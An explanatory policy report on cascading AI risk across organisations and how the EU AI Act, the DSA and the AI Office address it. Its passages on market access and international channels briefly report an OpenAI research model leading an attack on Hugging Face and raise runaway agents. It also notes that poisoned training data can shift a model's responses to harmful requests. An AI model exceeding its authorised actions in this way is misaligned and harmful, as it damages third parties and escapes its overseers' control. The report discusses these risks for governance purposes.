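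When harm passes from one organisation to the next, the value of a fast response depends on how quickly the harm spreads. If the number of affected organisations starts at one and doubles every hour, four are affected after two hours and 1,024 after ten. In recent incidents, stopping the fault or closing the flaw has taken between 78 minutes and 88 days. To compare the speed of response with the speed of spread, investigators would need to record when each incident began, when somebody noticed it and when it stopped, and how many organisations were affected at each point. These records would go out of date as monitoring and agents became faster.

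## Why is risk that crosses organisations hard to regulate?

A regulator needs records from many organisations to find out how quickly a fault spread and who could have stopped it. For example, when a hospital buys software built on another company's AI model, the hospital, the software firm and the model provider each have only some of the records. These organisations may also answer to different authorities in different countries.

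### Nobody has a full list of users

Suppose a provider sells a model to 50 software firms, and each firm sells a product built on it to 200 clinics. The provider has only 50 direct customers, but a fault in the model could reach 10,000 clinics, most of which have never dealt with the provider. If the provider also sells through cloud platforms, it may be unable to identify some of the platforms' customers.

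*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, reports that Google's platform offered over 130 models and Microsoft's over 1,700. Such platforms could pass on warnings about incidents and security flaws, but the AI Act gives them no clear role.

Even the authority that receives incident reports may lack an overview of them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the AI Act requires. But the European Commission did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

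Meyers and colleagues want companies in all industries to share incident reports in a standard format, with protection for trade secrets. People could then see which products had failed in the same way, even if nobody knew the products shared a model. But incident reports can't reveal a dependence that has yet to cause trouble. To find those, other industries would need something like the register of technology contracts that EU law requires financial firms to keep.

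### What the AI Act counts

The AI Act's main indicator of systemic risk is a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach only 7% of it, even if every hospital in a country used the model to read referral letters.

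A provider above the threshold has to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, but under the Act this argument is meant to succeed only "exceptionally".

A fixed computing threshold has advantages. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training begins, and outsiders can check the figure. More computing has also generally produced more capable models, which more people use. Hacker and colleagues, who criticise the Act's definition of systemic risk, accept that legislators may have good reasons to limit which models the strictest duties cover. A clear limit can spare small companies, make the law predictable and let the authority concentrate on the most likely sources of harm.

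But the number doesn't measure reach or dependence. Meyers and colleagues also warn that companies and officials may argue about the count, or manipulate it, instead of examining the risk. They suggest the number of users as a simpler measure that is harder to manipulate, though every possible measure misses something.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
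| Computing used in training | Before release | A small model that many organisations depend on |
| Number of users | After release | A few users whose decisions affect many other people |
| Results of capability tests | Before release, with later updates | Abilities that the testers did not discover |
| Number of essential services that rely on the model | After adoption, if those services report it | Dependence hidden behind another supplier |

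### The "most advanced" models and the EU market

Hacker and colleagues object mainly to the definition behind the threshold. The Act ties systemic risk to "the most advanced" models, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better one. A model could fall below the standard while 100 hospitals still used it exactly as before.

The clause also fits poorly with errors that become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. A provider could argue that this risk is not specific to advanced models, since older ones hallucinate more. One could reply that an advanced model's false statements are more convincing and therefore do more damage, but Hacker and colleagues think this argument would succeed only in some cases.

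The Act further requires a significant impact on the EU market. A model that unfairly moved members of a minority down the waiting lists for public housing could seriously harm thousands of people without any obvious effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues would read "market" broadly enough to include the fundamental rights that EU law protects within it, and would eventually remove the condition. The condition may matter less in practice than they fear, since they find that large-scale discrimination meets it because biased hiring and lending also damage the economy.

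Hacker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Code of Practice. Of the four risks that it tells every provider to consider, only harmful manipulation touches on fundamental rights, and only slightly. The Code also tells providers to look for other risks, including to health and fundamental rights, but they doubt that these will get the same attention. The faulty update that drops the word "not" would fall among these other risks, so providers are less certain to assess it.

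One proposal is for the law to define systemic risk by the harm and how far it can spread, and to state separately which models the strictest duties cover. Legislators could still use a computing-power threshold to choose those models without implying that smaller ones are harmless. The most workable version would probably keep that threshold as an early trigger and add a later one for models that many essential services have come to rely on.

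### Abilities that a model gains after training

A test before release can also miss abilities a model gains later. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains" and describes three types.

Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. With one such technique, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as some larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from resources the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data.

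These gains don't change the amount of computing used to train the original model, so a company could turn a model below the EU threshold into a much more capable product without the model crossing it. Such additions often cost little compared with training a new model, and once someone publishes a good method, others can copy it.

Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models and add rules for the products built on models, the organisations that provide them, how people delegate work to agents, how agents deal with each other, and the cloud services where models run. Cloud rules would help against a dangerous system that needs a lot of computing power, but not against a small model running on a hospital's own machine.

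Some of these rules would move duties from developers like Google to their customers, so the Google authors have a stake in the question. But their technical point is sound, and they recognise that their proposals face serious legal and practical obstacles. They also name monoculture and cascading failures as effects that nobody can predict by testing one model. More thorough testing would not help, because these effects depend on who uses the model and how those users are connected.

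### Who has to tell whom?

The provider knows how it built the model, and the hospital knows what happens to the summaries. A regulator needs to know both to judge whether a fault is dangerous. Meyers and colleagues argue that the AI Act divides responsibility along a fairly simple chain, in which one company supplies a model, another builds a system on it, and a third uses that system.

Suppose a doctor discovers that the summary tool has dropped the word "not" and a patient has been seriously harmed. If the tool counts as a "high-risk" system under the Act, the hospital must tell the software firm and the authorities. The firm must report to the authorities within 15 days and investigate. But the Act does not require the hospital or the firm to tell the company that made the model.

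Warnings can also fail to pass from a model's provider to its customers. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must report a serious incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. But the provider has no specific duty to warn its other customers, so the bank and the recruiter could go on using the faulty update. If the model does not count as posing systemic risk, the Act does not require its provider to report even fatal incidents.

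When Meyers and colleagues wrote, the Commission was proposing to delay parts of the Act. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. The gaps that Meyers and colleagues found are things the Act leaves out, so the postponement does not fix them.

Supply chains are also less orderly than the Act assumes. A product may send easy letters to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better model, and the cheap model may have been trained on a third company's output. Unless the software firm records which model produced each summary, it may not know which company to ask about an error.

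Changing a model complicates this further. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a company as the provider of a new model if its changes used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. But in the experiments with poisoned data described earlier, a small number of examples could change how a model responds to harmful requests. A company can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably while using far less computing than that.

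Meyers and colleagues would still make one company mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicate checks. After that, every company in the chain would have to share the information that others need to deal with an incident. They want the AI Office to explain what this includes, and suggest standard forms and perhaps a way to settle disputes. Amazon and Microsoft, which run model platforms, were among the paper's supporters, though the views are the authors' own. Until the law changes, a hospital with enough bargaining power can ask for a warning clause in its contract.

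### Why each organisation protects too little

Better information would not solve every problem, because each organisation pays for all of its own safeguards while others get part of the benefit. Nagaraj and Lee show how this leads organisations to spend too little on protection when a fault at one can spread to others.

As a simple example, take a hospital and a pharmacy whose AI agents exchange orders. Without safeguards, faults that start at either one cost it €60,000 a year directly. Half of this harm passes to the other, half of that passes back, and so on. Faults that start at the hospital therefore cost the hospital

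60,000 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = €80,000

and the pharmacy

60,000 × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …) = €40,000

The same is true in reverse for faults that start at the pharmacy. Each organisation can prevent a share c of its own faults at a yearly cost of €80,000 × c². Preventing half costs €20,000, and preventing three-quarters costs €45,000. The table shows the hospital's yearly spending on safeguards plus its expected harm.

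| The hospital prevents | The pharmacy prevents half | The pharmacy prevents three-quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of its faults | €80,000 | €70,000 |
| Three-quarters of its faults | €85,000 | €75,000 |

Preventing three-quarters of its faults instead of half would cost the hospital an extra €25,000. It would save the hospital €20,000 and the pharmacy €10,000, so together they would gain €5,000, but the hospital itself would lose €5,000 whatever the pharmacy does. The pharmacy has the same incentive, so each prevents only half of its faults and bears a total cost of €80,000. If both prevented three-quarters, each would bear €75,000.

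For two identical organisations, the general result is that each chooses

1/(1 + t)

of the protection that would be best for both, where t is the share of harm that passes across the link. Here t is one half, so each provides two-thirds of the best level. The formula holds as long as the best level is below complete prevention.

In a larger network, the shortfall is greatest at the organisations that can pass harm to the most others, directly or through intermediaries. A wholesaler that supplies hundreds of pharmacies would fall further short than any one pharmacy. In an example with 200 firms, Nagaraj and Lee calculated that compulsory minimum levels of prevention reduced expected harm by 39.1%, though they chose the numbers for illustration, not as a forecast. A fall in expected harm overstates the gain unless the cost of the extra safeguards is subtracted. In the hospital and pharmacy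 example, expected harm halves, but total costs fall by only about 6%.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that persuading organisations to cooperate would not be enough, because each does better with less protection even if the others do more. Their two remedies are to cut the links through which harm spreads or to set a compulsory minimum level of protection. Two organisations that know each other could also agree a contract. The pharmacy could pay the hospital €7,000 to do more, and both would be better off. Such contracts are much harder to arrange among 200 firms that do not know how they are connected.

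A regulator would have a similar difficulty. Ideally, it would demand most from the organisations that can endanger the most others, but it would need the missing map of dependencies to identify them. Without one, it could set the same minimum for everyone, but that would be too strict for isolated organisations and too lenient for the wholesaler.

### One fault under several laws

Suppose a large search engine uses a general-purpose model to write its answers, and the answers include a false claim that a bank has stopped withdrawals. Worried customers then take out their money. At least three sets of EU rules could apply.

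| Rules | What the authority would examine | Main authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | How the provider tested the model and responded to the fault | The AI Office |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | How the search engine limited the spread of false answers | The European Commission |
| Financial rules | Whether the bank can pay its customers and, if it uses the model itself, how it manages the supplier | Financial supervisors |

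Each authority could do its job properly without examining how the false answers and the withdrawals reinforced each other. The search engine would report on its users, the provider on its model, and the bank on its cash.

The DSA already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. To avoid duplicate work, under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the corresponding AI Act duties for models inside these services should be "presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover, but somebody has to identify those risks first. An assessment of false search results, for example, might not reveal that the same model can help with a cyberattack.

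Hacker and colleagues propose a joint assessment called "reciprocal risk analysis". The search engine's operator would examine how the model changes the search engine's existing risks, and the model's provider would examine how the search engine's reach changes the model's risks. They would also look for dangers that arise only when the two are combined. This would take more work than an assessment by one company, but probably less than two separate assessments that miss the main danger.

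Overlap between laws can also be useful. On 2 December 2026, the AI Act's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will enforce it. The same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. The AI Act applies to the companies that make or supply the systems, while the DSA applies to the services through which people find them.

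### Providers in other countries

A country can suffer harm from a model whose developer it does not supervise. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI wrote to it.

The EU influences foreign companies most strongly by controlling access to its market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can restrict a model's availability and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. The Commission has also sent questions to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

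Controlling market access works less well against harm that starts in a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a ban on selling it in Europe would not have prevented the attack. Even if a provider delays or skips a European launch, its agents can still reach European computers over the internet.

Countries also disagree about how much to regulate, and the White House accord, for example, is voluntary. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen's concern that global competition may push companies to sell products they haven't tested enough. A government that sets strict rules may fear its companies will fall behind, much as the hospital loses money if it alone improves its safeguards.

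In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for sharing information about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI itself missed the Medicare breach for weeks. The channel also would not have warned Australia, because it connects only the United States and China.

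An agreement among more countries could at least settle what counts as an incident and require a warning to any country where an organisation has suffered harm. This would be easier to negotiate than common safety standards, because governments would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that Brussels was interested in a global AI deal after the US midterm elections.

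### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Providers have longer to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began.

The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that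 had not published the required summaries of their training data, and it also covered copyright.

By October the Commission was reviewing the replies and could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. On 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face ended, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents of the previous months. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which cases had happened in Europe. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work.

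All the enforcement steps made public by 2 December were requests for information. That is a normal start, and Virkkunen said investigations could follow. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A provider also risks a fine if its answers are false or misleading.

The office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. It could hardly repeat OpenAI's costly search of its own records for past incidents, and even an honest company may report too few incidents because it has not found the rest. The office could instead require providers to keep records that nobody can alter and let outside investigators search random samples. If the investigators found incidents that a company had missed, the office would know the company's count was too low.

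Meyers and colleagues expect the number of providers whose models might pose systemic risk to stay small enough for the AI Office to study each one closely. If they are right, the office should come to rely less on the computing threshold as it gains experience. Supervising the many thousands of organisations that use those models is a much larger task, and most of it falls to national authorities.
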